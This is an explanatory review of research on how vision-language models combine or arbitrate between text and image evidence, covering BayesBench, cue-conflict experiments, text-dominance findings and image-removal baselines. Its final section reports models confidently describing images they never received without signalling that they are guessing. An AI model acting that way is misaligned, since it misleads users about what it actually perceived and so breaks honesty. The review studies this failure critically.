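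A low ratio can still be a useful warning, since the same image weight would reduce accuracy far more if the image were badly blurred. But the ratio doesn't show whether GPT-5 Mini would adjust the weight in that case.

### Did GPT-5 Mini blend its inputs or change its method?

When given both the text and the image, GPT-5 Mini may sometimes have calculated the distance from the text and sometimes estimated it from the image, without ever blending the two. The path description is enough to calculate the distance exactly. If the path ends three steps to the right of its start and four steps above it, the distance is five. This calculation takes several steps, and GPT-5 Mini was the only model in the study with some built-in reasoning left on. Ma and colleagues attribute its near-perfect text results to that reasoning.

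The two explanations can produce the same error. A constant image weight of 0.1 gives a combined error of 0.022, and so does a model that calculates the distance on 99% of trials and relies on the image for the other 1%. That model would handle almost every trial correctly but occasionally choose a poor method. The image might also have led GPT-5 Mini to reason less carefully about the text, without the image's content influencing the answer.

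Some evidence suggests that models change their method with the format. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) analysed more than 5,000 errors and found that models were far less likely to reason step by step, and made more calculation errors, when they received text as an image. Performance on mazes seems especially sensitive to such changes. On *SpatialBench*, a set of maze tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed completely without step-by-step reasoning but scored 78% with it. Even with step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on small mazes fell from 86% to 34% when a visual grid replaced a list of tokens.

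These results concern a change of format or instructions, whereas BayesBench added an image to text that was already complete. *TokenSwap* (2026) reports a closer experiment, in which adding plain white images to questions with their full text left accuracy within one percentage point of the text-only result. An extra image therefore doesn't always disrupt a model's use of text, but a white image, unlike a picture of a maze, offers no alternative way to answer.

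Studies of other models have found both switching between text and image and blending the two. In an experiment by Xie and Alanwar with a marker on a ruled line, 39 to 78% of answers, depending on the model, exactly matched the midpoint of the interval given in the text. An average image weight of 0.3 often meant that the model copied the text on most trials and read the image on the rest. By contrast, *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) found that a weighted blend predicted the preferences of four open models better than a rule that follows the more confident input.

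GPT-5 Mini's individual answers could show which explanation is right. If the model always blends the two inputs, each combined answer would be off by about a tenth of the image-only error. If it occasionally switches to the image, most answers would be nearly exact and a few would be as inaccurate as image-only answers. A run with the path description and a blank image would also help, because any added error could not come from the image's content.

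### Variance of answers and variance of errors

The simpler reference combiner may also use the wrong variance. Reliability depends on how much a model's errors vary, but the paper defines the variances in its inverse-variance rule as those of the model's responses, and the appendix also refers to the variance of each modality's estimates. Responses vary mostly because the true values vary. If a perfect model judges paths of 10, 50 and 90 units, its responses vary widely even though its errors are all zero.

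If Ma and colleagues calculated the variances as the paper describes, the spread of the true values adds the same large amount to the text and image variances, which moves the weights towards one half. The true values have a variance of about 1 in normalised units. If GPT-5 Mini's errors on the maze are unrelated to the true values, its text responses would have a variance of 1.0001 and its image responses 1.04. The formula would then give the image a weight of 0.49.

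The distortion can be worse when a model shifts its answers towards the middle of the range, because those answers vary less and the formula treats them as more reliable. In the extreme case, a model that answered 50 to every image would have a response variance of zero, and the formula would give all the weight to the image.

The table compares the two calculations, with independent errors in the first two rows:

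| Text error | Image answers | Image weight from error variance | Reference error | Image weight from response variance | Reference error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Unbiased, error 0.2 | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 0.49 | 0.098 |
| 0.2 | Unbiased, error 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | Shifted halfway to the middle, error 0.5 | 0.0004 | 0.010 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The choice of calculation makes no difference when the cues are equally good, but when one is much worse, using the response variance gives a reference that is easy to beat. In the first row, a combined error of 0.022 gives an efficiency of 0.46 against the correct reference and about 4.5 against the faulty one.

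This makes GPT-5 Mini's poor result harder to interpret. BayesBench's efficiency score averages a model's efficiencies against the two reference combiners. If the simpler combiner works as described, GPT-5 Mini's average on the maze can be below 1 only if its combined error is above about 0.054. With a constant blend, that requires an image weight of at least 0.27. So either GPT-5 Mini relied on the image quite heavily, or the code calculates the variance differently from the paper's description. Calculating it from repeated answers to the same question would leave out the spread of the true values, but the paper describes no such repeats.

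### How Llama-4 Maverick beat the linear reference

Llama-4 Maverick had its lowest error with both inputs on all three multimodal tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o improved on two. Llama-4 Maverick's error with both inputs was also lower than that of the linear reference. Ma and colleagues suggest that the model may combine text and image non-linearly, which no fixed weighted average can reproduce.

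The paper supports this by predicting the model's answers to both cues together from its answers to each cue alone. A random forest, a flexible method that averages many decision trees, fitted the answers better than the linear formulas did. But a random forest can fit random noise in the data used to build it, and the paper doesn't describe a test on answers left out of the fitting.

A reference weakened by the wrong variance could also explain the result. A prior could too, even if every step of the combination is linear. Suppose the true values and the errors are normally distributed, the true values have a variance of 1, and each cue has an independent error with a variance of 1. An ideal observer with one cue moves its estimate halfway from the cue towards the mean of the true values. With two cues it has better evidence, so it moves only a third of the way from their average towards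 the mean. Averaging its two single-cue estimates still gives a value halfway to the mean, which is too far. The ideal observer's error is 0.58 and the average's is 0.61, and dividing the second by the first gives an efficiency of 1.06.

The oracle doesn't remove this advantage. If it stretches the single-cue answers to undo the shift, it loses the benefit of the prior, and its error rises to 0.71. The observer's efficiency is then 1.22. The advantage is large here because the cues are poor. It falls to about 1% if each cue alone gives an error of about 0.2.

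Models in the study clearly used information about earlier values. Their errors increased when the researchers put a misleading range in the prompt. Llama-4 Maverick also shifted its estimates of line ratios towards the middle, as an observer with a prior would. Its result is good evidence that it benefited from having both inputs, but much weaker evidence that it combined them non-linearly.

The paper also suggests that Llama-4 Maverick combines cues more efficiently than some biological systems, including people. That comparison relies on earlier perception experiments, because the paper reports no efficiency for its own volunteers.

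### Blurred images

To test reweighting, Ma and colleagues blurred the images and left the text unchanged. In one version the blur was constant, and in another it increased from trial to trial. When estimating line ratios, many of the models gave the image less weight when it was blurred, as an ideal observer would. So not all the models used fixed weights, although some of the measured change could come from the method used to estimate the weights.

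The paper's regression finds the mix of text-only and image-only answers that best matches the combined answers. The image-only answers come from separate requests, so part of their error is random and doesn't recur when the model gets both inputs. This makes the estimated image weight too low. Suppose the true image weight is 0.2 and the model reads the text exactly. If half of the variance in the image errors recurs in the combined condition, the estimated weight is 0.1. If blur makes the errors more random, so that only a fifth of the variance recurs, the estimate falls to 0.04 even though the true weight is still 0.2. Blur could also cause misreadings that do recur, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

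Basavaraj and Chandel corrected for the same problem in their own experiments. They asked each question twice, with the answer options in opposite orders, and used the difference between the results to estimate the measurement noise. They then removed the effect of this noise from the weights. In tests on simulated models with known weights, this method recovered the correct values, whereas ordinary regression gave weights too close to zero.

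### The trend across models and later evidence

The trend for more accurate models to combine cues more efficiently is partly built into the measure, because the efficiency ratio divides by the model's error in the combined condition. A model that does well in that condition by chance therefore scores better on both accuracy and efficiency. The trend also comes from only nine models, and the paper's error bars cover just the middle 68% of its resampled results, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

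The tasks are also artificial. This lets the researchers control what each input shows, but people rarely give a model both a picture of a line and a drawing of the same line made from keyboard characters. A model that relies too much on a maze image may not rely too much on a blurred photograph with a precise caption.

Ma and colleagues posted their paper on 2 December 2025 and have not revised it. There appears to have been no peer review, replication or run on 2026 models since. In June 2026, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues introduced an unrelated benchmark, also called *BayesBench*, which tests how language models update their beliefs as evidence arrives over several turns of a conversation.

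Newer models still often do better from text than from images. In one control experiment in *TwinICL* (2026), adding example inputs without answers to the prompt lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from images but left its perfect score from text unchanged. *TokenSwap* found that every model it tested lost accuracy when images replaced words in a question. The average loss was 13.5 percentage points with one image and about 20 with more, and reasoning models lost less. Models with such gaps should give images less weight when they have both inputs, but these results don't show whether they do. *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding* (2026) extends the work on estimating magnitudes to a newer model, but its pilot study uses only images.

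The closest follow-up to BayesBench is the marker experiment that Xie and Alanwar published in September 2026. They gave slightly different positions for the marker in the text and the image, which let them measure directly how much weight a model put on each. They calculated each cue's reliability from the model's errors when it had only that cue, which avoids the problem with response variance. They degraded the text as well as the image, by giving the marker's position as anything from an exact value to an interval half as long as the line. Phi-4 Multimodal, the only model in both studies, adjusted its weights the least of the six they tested, at 11% of the ideal observer's rate. It was also one of the two worst at reading the line.

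## Experiments in which text and image disagree

In BayesBench, text and image always showed the same quantity, so Ma and colleagues had to infer indirectly how much weight each model gave to each. Other researchers make the two cues disagree by a known amount and calculate the weights from where the answer falls between the two values. Ernst and Banks used this method with a ridge that looked one height and felt another.

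### Why a small conflict reveals the weights

When the cues agree except for random error, an experimenter doesn't know how far apart they are on any trial and sees only how their weights affect the total error. In the earlier example with two equally good cues, 100 trials would probably be too few to detect that one cue had a weight of 0.7 when the best weight was 0.5.

Suppose the experimenter now shifts one cue up or down at random, by as much as that cue's typical error. A model that gives this cue a weight of 0.7 will shift its answers by 0.7 times as much. From the same 100 trials, the experimenter can estimate the weight with a standard error of about 0.08, which is usually enough to detect a weight that is wrong by 0.2.

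The conflict has to be small, because a model may reasonably stop combining cues that lie far apart.

### A marker on a ruled line

Xie and Alanwar used this method in their marker experiment with six open vision-language models. The line ran from 0 to 1, with tick marks every tenth. They made the image less reliable by spreading the marker into a wider blob and adding pixel noise, and the text less reliable by widening the interval it gave for the marker's position. Image and text each had six levels of reliability, giving 36 combinations with 250 trials each. The positions indicated by the image and the text differed by 0, 0.05 or 0.10, and they told the models in the prompt that both sources described the same marker.

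The researchers also ran 200 trials per level with each cue alone. They used the models' errors on these trials to calculate how much weight an ideal observer with the same single-cue errors would give the image in each combination. They plotted the model's actual weights against the ideal ones. If the ideal weight rises by 0.4 and the model's rises by 0.2, the slope is 0.5.

The ideal observer has two versions. One treats the text as a measurement with normally distributed error. The other takes an interval literally, so the marker is equally likely to be anywhere inside it and can't be outside. The main results use the literal version, which better matches a sentence such as "between 0.4 and 0.6".

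| Model | Slope, normal error | Slope, literal interval | Literal interval, no instruction to combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 | Not run |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

All six models adjusted their weights in the right direction, but by too little. The size of the shortfall depends on the choice of ideal observer, since two models look almost perfect against the first version. The adjustment didn't depend on an instruction to combine the sources. Four of the five models run without one had slightly or clearly higher slopes.

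Idefics3-8B and Phi-4 Multimodal had the lowest slopes and were also the worst at reading the ruler. The ideal weights already allow for each model's errors, so poor reading alone doesn't justify a low slope. But it may distort the measurement, because the ideal observer reads the image without bias, whereas a poor reader may shift its readings towards the middle of the line. If it shifts them halfway to the middle, its readings move only half as far as the marker, and the measured weight is half of what the model gave them.

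The average weights also hide switching between cues, since 39 to 78% of answers copied the text's midpoint. Switching produces larger errors than averaging the cues, even when the average weight is right. Suppose two equally good cues each have an error of 1, and a model copies one on half of the trials and the other on the rest. Its average weight is the ideal 0.5, but its error is still 1, whereas averaging the cues would reduce it to 0.71. A slope near 1 therefore doesn't show that a model gains accuracy from having both cues.

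When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler, which made the image much harder to read, five of the models gave the image an average weight of at most 0.07, against ideal weights of 0.02 to 0.20. With the sharpest marker and an exact sentence, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the image a weight of 0.70. The researchers call this overuse, and an observer who took the sentence literally would ignore the image. But when a sharp marker is visibly 0.10 away from its stated position, the conflict is no longer small compared with the noise, and an observer could reasonably conclude that the sentence is wrong.

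### Adding up the evidence for each answer

Most questions about images have words for answers, which a model can't average, so Barua and colleagues measured how strongly models preferred one answer over another. They collected 2,765 questions about scanned documents, photographs and street scenes, each with a passage that supported a different answer from the image. For example, one scanned invoice has the number 100001, but the passage gives 52479. They blurred the images at six levels and replaced the passage's words with random ones, also at six levels, from none of the words to all of them. They tested every combination on four small open models.

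For each item they compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the two answers and took the logarithm of the odds. A positive value favours the text's answer and a negative value the image's. They measured this preference with the question alone, which gives the prior, then with the passage added, with the image added, and with both. The evidence from the passage is the amount by which the passage alone moves the preference away from the prior, and the same goes for the image. Their rule for the preference with both inputs is:

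preference = (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence) + prior

When both weights are 1, this is Bayes' rule for independent cues, which amounts to multiplying the odds. The text weight divided by the image weight measures integration bias, a lasting tendency to weight one modality's evidence more heavily than the other's. The strength of the evidence can vary from item to item, but the weights are fixed for a given model and dataset.

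Suppose a model has no prior preference between two answers. The text favours one with log-odds of 4, or about 55 to 1, and the image favours the other with log-odds of 2, or about 7 to 1. If the model gives text a weight of 0.6 and images a weight of 1, the text contributes 2.4 and the image −2. The total of 0.4 gives the text's answer a probability of about 60%, so the model follows the text even though it gives images more weight. If a few garbled words reduce the text's log-odds to 3, the total becomes −0.2 and the model follows the image, although its weights haven't changed.

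Barua and colleagues fitted the two weights on conditions with at most one degraded input, then predicted the preferences for new items with both inputs degraded. The table gives the share of variation that the rule predicted (R²), averaged over the three datasets. It gives the two ratios as ranges across the datasets, and the evidence ratio is for clean inputs.

| Model | R², weighted sum | R², more confident input only | Text weight ÷ image weight | Text evidence ÷ image evidence |
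|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.85 | 0.61 | 1.06–1.45 | 1.4–2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.56–0.68 | 1.4–2.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.96–1.27 | 1.4–3.8 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.56–0.65 | 1.9–3.1 |

A rule that follows whichever input the model is more confident about did much worse than the weighted sum, which the researchers take as evidence that models blend the two inputs. Part of that gap arises because the weighted sum has two fitted weights, while the other rule has no fitted numbers. With both weights fixed at 1, the sum still did better in all four models, but only by 0.03 to 0.11, so the advantage of blending is smaller than it appears in the table.

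For these four models, at least, a weighted sum fits almost as well as more complicated rules. Adding a term that let one input's influence depend on the other's strength raised R² by at most 0.001. A random forest, the flexible method that Ma and colleagues used to argue that Llama-4 Maverick combines cues non-linearly, raised it by at most 0.015 on items left out of the fitting.

The weights also transferred to other kinds of damage. The researchers blacked out parts of the image instead of blurring it, and rewrote the passages so that they supported their answers more and more vaguely instead of garbling them. After measuring the evidence again, they predicted the new preferences with the old weights. R² was within 0.021 of the value with newly fitted weights. This is good evidence that the weights describe something stable about each model, at least within a dataset. The rule also worked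 on larger versions of three of the models, with R² between 0.76 and 0.87.

This result may be compatible with the copying in the marker experiment, although the two seem to conflict. Barua and colleagues measured probabilities, and a model can add up the evidence smoothly and still give one answer or the other. Xie and Alanwar ran their models at a temperature of zero, so each model always produced its most probable output. If the text's number was even slightly more probable than any other, the model would copy it every time.

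The size of the weights depends partly on how they are fitted. Almost all of them are below 1 when fitted to individual items, partly because noise in the single-input measurements makes the weights look smaller. When the researchers fitted the averages for each condition instead, most of the weights moved closer to 1. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash preferred visual evidence under both methods, but some of the text bias in the other two models appeared only in the item-level fits. For example, Gemma3-4B's ratio on the street scenes fell from 1.27 to 0.95.

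An integration bias may also improve a model's answers. The evidence in this rule is the model's own confidence, which may be too high. If a model is overconfident whenever it reads a passage, a text weight of 0.6 could bring its combined answer closer to the correct odds. Barua and colleagues use the rule to describe what models do, and don't claim that the weights are optimal.

### Blind faith in text

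Separating evidence from weight changes the meaning of a well-known earlier result. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) reported that vision-language models have "blind faith in text". They added a passage to each of 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and the brands shown on web pages. One version of the passage supported the correct answer, one supported a wrong answer, and one was irrelevant. In a sentence before the passage, they warned the model that the passage might contain errors.

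The researchers measured each model's text preference on items for which its text-only and image-only answers differed. Among the final answers that matched one of the two, the text preference is the share that matched the text. The table gives results for five of the ten models on general questions about photographs:

| Model | Accuracy without a passage | Accuracy with a false passage | Text preference with a false passage |
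|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3% | 49.3% | 59.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

Accuracy on the ordinary benchmark predicted these results poorly. Of the five models, Qwen2-VL-7B scored highest without a passage but lost 35 points when Deng and colleagues added a false one. Claude Sonnet scored lowest without a passage and lost no points with the false one. The models are old, but the comparison is direct evidence that a high score on the ordinary benchmark doesn't show how a model will treat an unreliable second source.

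It is less clear whether models follow the text because they give it more weight than the image. A model can easily read an answer that a passage states outright, but it has to find the image's answer among many details. Barua and colleagues reused Deng and colleagues' passages for two of their own three datasets, and on those the text evidence was on average 1.4 to 2.8 times as strong as the image evidence. A model that weighted text and images equally would often follow the text under these conditions, and so would some models that weighted images more. Consistent with this, models in Deng and colleagues' own data tended to follow the image when they were confident about it and unsure about the text.

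This explanation may not hold for every model. Barua and colleagues didn't test the LLaVA models, which had some of the strongest text preferences and may well have a real bias. Whatever its cause, the preference for text also made the models less accurate, because the passages were false. The prompt had warned about errors, so an observer who took the warning seriously would have given the passage less weight than its confident wording suggested. Telling the models to focus on the image had little effect. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the average text preference was 14.2% with that instruction and 16.8% with an instruction to focus on the text.

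### Uncertainty and the balance point

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, had already tried to separate a model's confidence from its preference. They created images of coloured shapes and made the target harder to identify by shrinking it, partly hiding it or adding other shapes. They paired the images with text that gave the target a different colour, either directly or through a clue, such as a comparison with the wings of a particular butterfly.

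They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and high when it spreads the probability over several. The relative uncertainty is the text entropy minus the image entropy, divided by the average of the two. If the text entropy is 0.3 and the image entropy is 0.9, the relative uncertainty is −1, so the model is more certain about the text.

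In all six models tested, from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families, the probability of following the text fell steadily as the text became more uncertain relative to the image. The models differed in their balance point, the relative uncertainty at which they followed text and image equally often. A negative balance point means that the model is biased toward images, because the text must be clearly less uncertain than the image for the model to follow it half of the time.

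The balance point can reverse a conclusion based on overall percentages. Qwen2.5-VL had a more negative balance point than Qwen2-VL, which suggests a stronger preference for images, even though Qwen2-VL followed the image more often. Qwen2-VL was better at reading these particular images, so more of the items favoured the image for that model.

A weakness of Zhang and colleagues' measure is that it depends only on the ratio of the two entropies. Entropies of 0.003 and 0.009 also give −1, although the model is then practically certain of both answers. The balance points did move closer to zero on items with high entropy, so they are not completely fixed. The balance points also don't always agree with the weights Barua and colleagues fitted. Zhang and colleagues found a clear preference for images in Qwen2.5-VL, whereas the fitted weights were roughly equal for the 7-billion-parameter version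 and mostly favoured text for the 3-billion-parameter version. The tasks differed, and an "inherent" preference may partly depend on the task.

### What a conflict cannot show

Deng and colleagues could count errors because the image always had the correct answer, but many conflict tests have no correct answer. *MC²*, one of the tests used in *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026), has 2,000 items in which the image supports one answer and the text supports another. If a photograph shows a clear sky and its caption describes an overcast one, nothing in the item establishes which is right, so a model that chooses the caption has shown a preference but hasn't made an error. To call the preference a mistake, a researcher needs the correct answer or evidence of how reliable each source is.

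The best response to such an item may be to point out the conflict. Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, tested whether models do this. When two texts or two images contradicted each other, models recognised the contradiction about 90% of the time. When a text contradicted an image, the rate fell as low as 3%. Poor image perception can't explain the drop, because the models noticed contradictions between two images about as often as between two texts. A test that accepts only the text's answer or the image's answer can't detect this failure, because it gives the model no way to report a conflict.

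When the text and image conflict strongly, it may also be right to reject one of them altogether. The prompt in the marker experiment ruled this out, but a sensible reader might do it with Barua and colleagues' items, where the answers contradict each other completely. The weights that fit those items may not apply when a caption and a photograph differ slightly, or when they support the same answer to different degrees.

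The order of the inputs can also affect whether a model follows the text or the image. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) points out that if the text always comes in the same place in the prompt, a model that seems to rely on text may be relying on that position instead. Deng and colleagues found that Phi-3.5 followed the text more when it came before the image, but in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), putting the text first and the image last often shifted models towards the image. A fair test therefore has to use both orders.

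That paper also has some of the few results for newer models. The researchers gave models a statement that contradicted what the models already knew, either as ordinary text or as a picture of the same words, and measured the difference in how often the models accepted it. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the picture by 43% and GPT-5.4 by 15%. On another, the figures were 23% and 4%. The LLaVA models favoured ordinary text throughout. Text dominance is therefore not a general property of vision-language models, though a picture of words is an unusual kind of image.

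Models can also favor words written inside a picture over the rest of the picture. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gave seven models a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" written over it and prompted them to name the animal. Six answered "Dog" in all 50 trials, in both English and Chinese. Both cues were in the image, so a test that only compares image input with text input would miss this conflict.

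### Perception or arbitration

A model that perceives the relevant detail in an image but still favours something else has failed at arbitration, not perception. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tried to distinguish the two kinds of failure in ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They showed the models images that conflicted with their priors, using objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, and checked whether the models favoured the colour in the image or the usual one.

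The researchers compared the models' internal vectors for the blue banana with those for a yellow one. If the models had failed to detect the blue, the vectors should have differed less on the items they got wrong. The difference was about the same size whether the models got the item right or wrong, with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20 across the ten models. Probes trained on the vectors also identified the colour equally well in both cases, so the colour information was present even when the models answered incorrectly.

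This is good evidence against blindness as the main cause on these images. Two of the paper's other arguments add less. Across seven models, the success rate correlated with the gap between the final scores for the two colours, but a model chooses its answer from those scores, so the correlation is almost automatic. The researchers also replaced the model's internal vectors for the blue banana, at one layer, with those for a yellow banana, which switched 60 to 84% of answers from the image's colour to the usual one. But replacing all the vectors in effect shows the model a yellow banana, so it should answer "yellow" whether or not its arbitration is sound.

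The number of failures also depends on the scoring. By its final scores, InternVL2-8B favoured the image's colour on only 58% of the items. In a later experiment on a subset of the same items, its accuracy was 83.6% before Nooralahzadeh and colleagues shifted the vectors in the direction that separates altered from ordinary images. The shift raised accuracy by at most 3.8 points in the three models they tried.

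Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that a model chooses between text and image by working out which answer it would give if it stopped at each layer. When the two inputs were about equally persuasive, LLaVA-1.6-7B switched between the text's answer and the image's answer an average of 1.43 times across its layers. When one input was clearly easier, it switched an average of 0.71 times. This is consistent with a competition between two answers that the model has already formed, but it doesn't show what determines which one it gives.

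Deng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples, some with true passages and some with false or irrelevant ones. Its accuracy with false passages rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, while its accuracy without a passage fell slightly, from 79.5% to 77.5%. The model hadn't become better at reading photographs, so most of its earlier errors with false passages must have come from how it used the text. Its accuracy with true passages also fell, from 92.3% to 87.6%.

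Xie and Alanwar tested whether models rely more on a prior as the image gets worse. They changed the colours of objects in photographs, then gradually removed the colour from the whole picture. They asked the models for the colour of "the banana" or of "the object" inside a marked box. With full colour, naming the object lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.04 to 0.09. As the colour faded, the relative effect of the name grew in five of the six models, as it would in an ideal observer. Xie and Alanwar couldn't say whether it grew by the right amount, because their calculation of the ideal answer failed a check on objects with no typical colour.

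Perception still explains some of the cases in which a model chooses the text's answer over the image's. When Barua and colleagues gave their models a clean image and no passage, the models favoured the image's answer on only 69 to 91% of items, depending on the model and dataset. On the other items, either the model had misread the image or the image was ambiguous. Mild blur also moved Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the text's on scanned documents, where the answer is often in small print. It did not do so on photographs, where the model's preference changed more gradually.

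## Tests that remove the image from a benchmark

Researchers can test any existing benchmark by removing the images and asking the same questions. This is simpler than making text and image disagree, which requires a false passage or an altered picture for every item. A model's score without the images is its blind accuracy. High blind accuracy is a problem for the benchmark, but researchers can learn much less from it about how the model uses an image it receives.

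### Question-only baselines

From the start, designers of visual benchmarks have compared models with and without the image. The first VQA paper included a model that received only the question, and *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists several later examples. On Visual7W, a multiple-choice test about photographs, models given only the question and the answer options scored nearly as well as models that also had the image.

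Some of the patterns behind these scores were crude. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Modality Bias*, recall that "yes" was the right answer to 87% of the VQA questions that began "Do you see a". In MUSIC-AVQA, a test with sound and video, "yes" was the answer to more than 90% of some questions about whether the sound matched the instrument on screen.

Goyal and colleagues presented VQA v2, a dataset of paired images, at a conference in 2017. Another dataset, VQA-CP, kept the original questions but divided them so that the common answers in the training set differed from those in the test set.

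In 2020, Jack Hessel and Lillian Lee proposed a stricter test, which asks whether a model's score depends on any interaction between the modalities. Text and image interact when the effect of the image on the answer depends on the text. Hessel and Lee ran a trained model on every text in a sample paired with every image. For each pair, they then replaced the model's score for an answer with a sum:

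average score for this text over all images + average score for this image over all texts − overall average.

Hessel and Lee replaced a model's predictions with the sum of a text part and an image part, which leaves out any interaction between the two. If accuracy stays the same after the replacement, the model didn't need interactions to get its score on that benchmark. They applied this test to seven image-and-text classification tasks, and in many cases accuracy fell little or not at all.

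Judging whether a caption gives the time shown on a clock requires an interaction between the caption and the photograph, because neither favours "yes" by itself. But many tasks don't require an interaction. To combine independent cues correctly, a model adds the log-odds from each, and that sum contains no interaction. So a model can weight its inputs perfectly and still do equally well after the replacement.

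Large language models made the older problem worse because they store so much information about the world. Brown and colleagues give the example "How tall is the refrigerator?", which a model can answer from the usual size of refrigerators. Designers of newer benchmarks therefore used language models to filter out questions. MMStar's designers excluded questions that these models answered without the image, then reviewed the rest by hand. MMMU-Pro's designers began by removing the questions in an older test, MMMU, that text-only models got right.

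### Frontier models without images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 on six benchmarks, keeping the prompts unchanged but sending no images or video frames. The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. MMMU-Pro and Video-MMMU contain academic questions about images and videos, and Video-MME covers videos of many kinds. The other three benchmarks are medical or biological: VQA-RAD covers radiology, MicroVQA covers microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM covers expert medical knowledge. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images.

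The mirage score is a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. It includes lucky guesses, so it overstates how much the model can work out from the text. Suppose a model scores 56% without the images and 80% with them on a test with four options per question. Its mirage score is 56/80, or 0.70. Random guessing would score 25%, and subtracting this from both figures gives 31/55, or 0.56.

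Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks, so these scores can be corrected in the same way. Chance accuracy is 20% on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM and 25% on the version of MMMU-Pro they used.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Blind | Ratio | Ratio corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
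| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
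| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

After the correction, the text alone still accounts for between a quarter and two thirds of the accuracy above chance. But the figures are inconsistent with one of the paper's main claims, that blind accuracy exceeded the extra accuracy from images for every model on every benchmark. If that were true, every uncorrected ratio would be above 0.5, but two of Gemini 3 Pro's are slightly below. The counts may come from a separate run.

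Chance matters most for VQA-RAD, because every question in the version used was yes/no. If a model scores 70% with the images, random guessing would score about 50%, which gives a ratio of 0.71. The paper reports that medical benchmarks had the highest mirage scores, and suggests this is because expert medical questions are hard to write and medicine depends heavily on statistics. The number of answer options may also contribute.

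Asadi and colleagues also trained a model that can't accept images, a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. They used 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On a held-out test set, the model beat all the frontier models in the comparison and scored more than 10% above the average radiologist.

This result is strong evidence that the questions and options in ReXVQA give away many of the answers. It isn't a fair comparison of the models' skill, because the small model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source. It also can't show that models with vision ignore the X-rays, because the small model can't process images.

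### Guessing and silent omission

A model's blind accuracy also depends on whether researchers tell it that the image is missing. In the main experiment, they left out the image without comment, and the prompt still asked for an answer based on it. When they instead told GPT-5.1 that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 subjects, rose in 5 and stayed the same in 2.

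Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the question's text when told to guess, but also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as though it has an image. In a related test, naming the dataset in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that the model had learned something about these datasets in training.

The evidence for two modes is indirect. The comparison covers one model, and the prompt that told it to guess also asked for a written reason, so the two prompts differed in more than whether they mentioned the missing image. Whether or not the two modes exist, designers who screen questions by asking models to guess will miss some that a model can answer when the prompt doesn't mention the missing image.

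A separate fault is that models often answer as if they can see an image when they haven't been told it is missing. The researchers wrote 200 questions about images that didn't exist and measured the mirage rate, the share of answers that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed doubt. The rate averaged over 60% across the models they tested. When asked what object in the sky an image showed, GPT-4.1 answered Saturn, Claude Sonnet 4.5 the Moon and Gemini 3 Pro Mars, and each answer described visible features. The mirage rate was usually higher when the prompt told models to rely on the visual evidence.

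A missing image is a cue with no reliability, so a model should base its answer on the text and its prior. A good guess without the image is therefore consistent with sensible weighting. The fault is that the model describes an image it never received, so the user can't tell that the answer is a guess.

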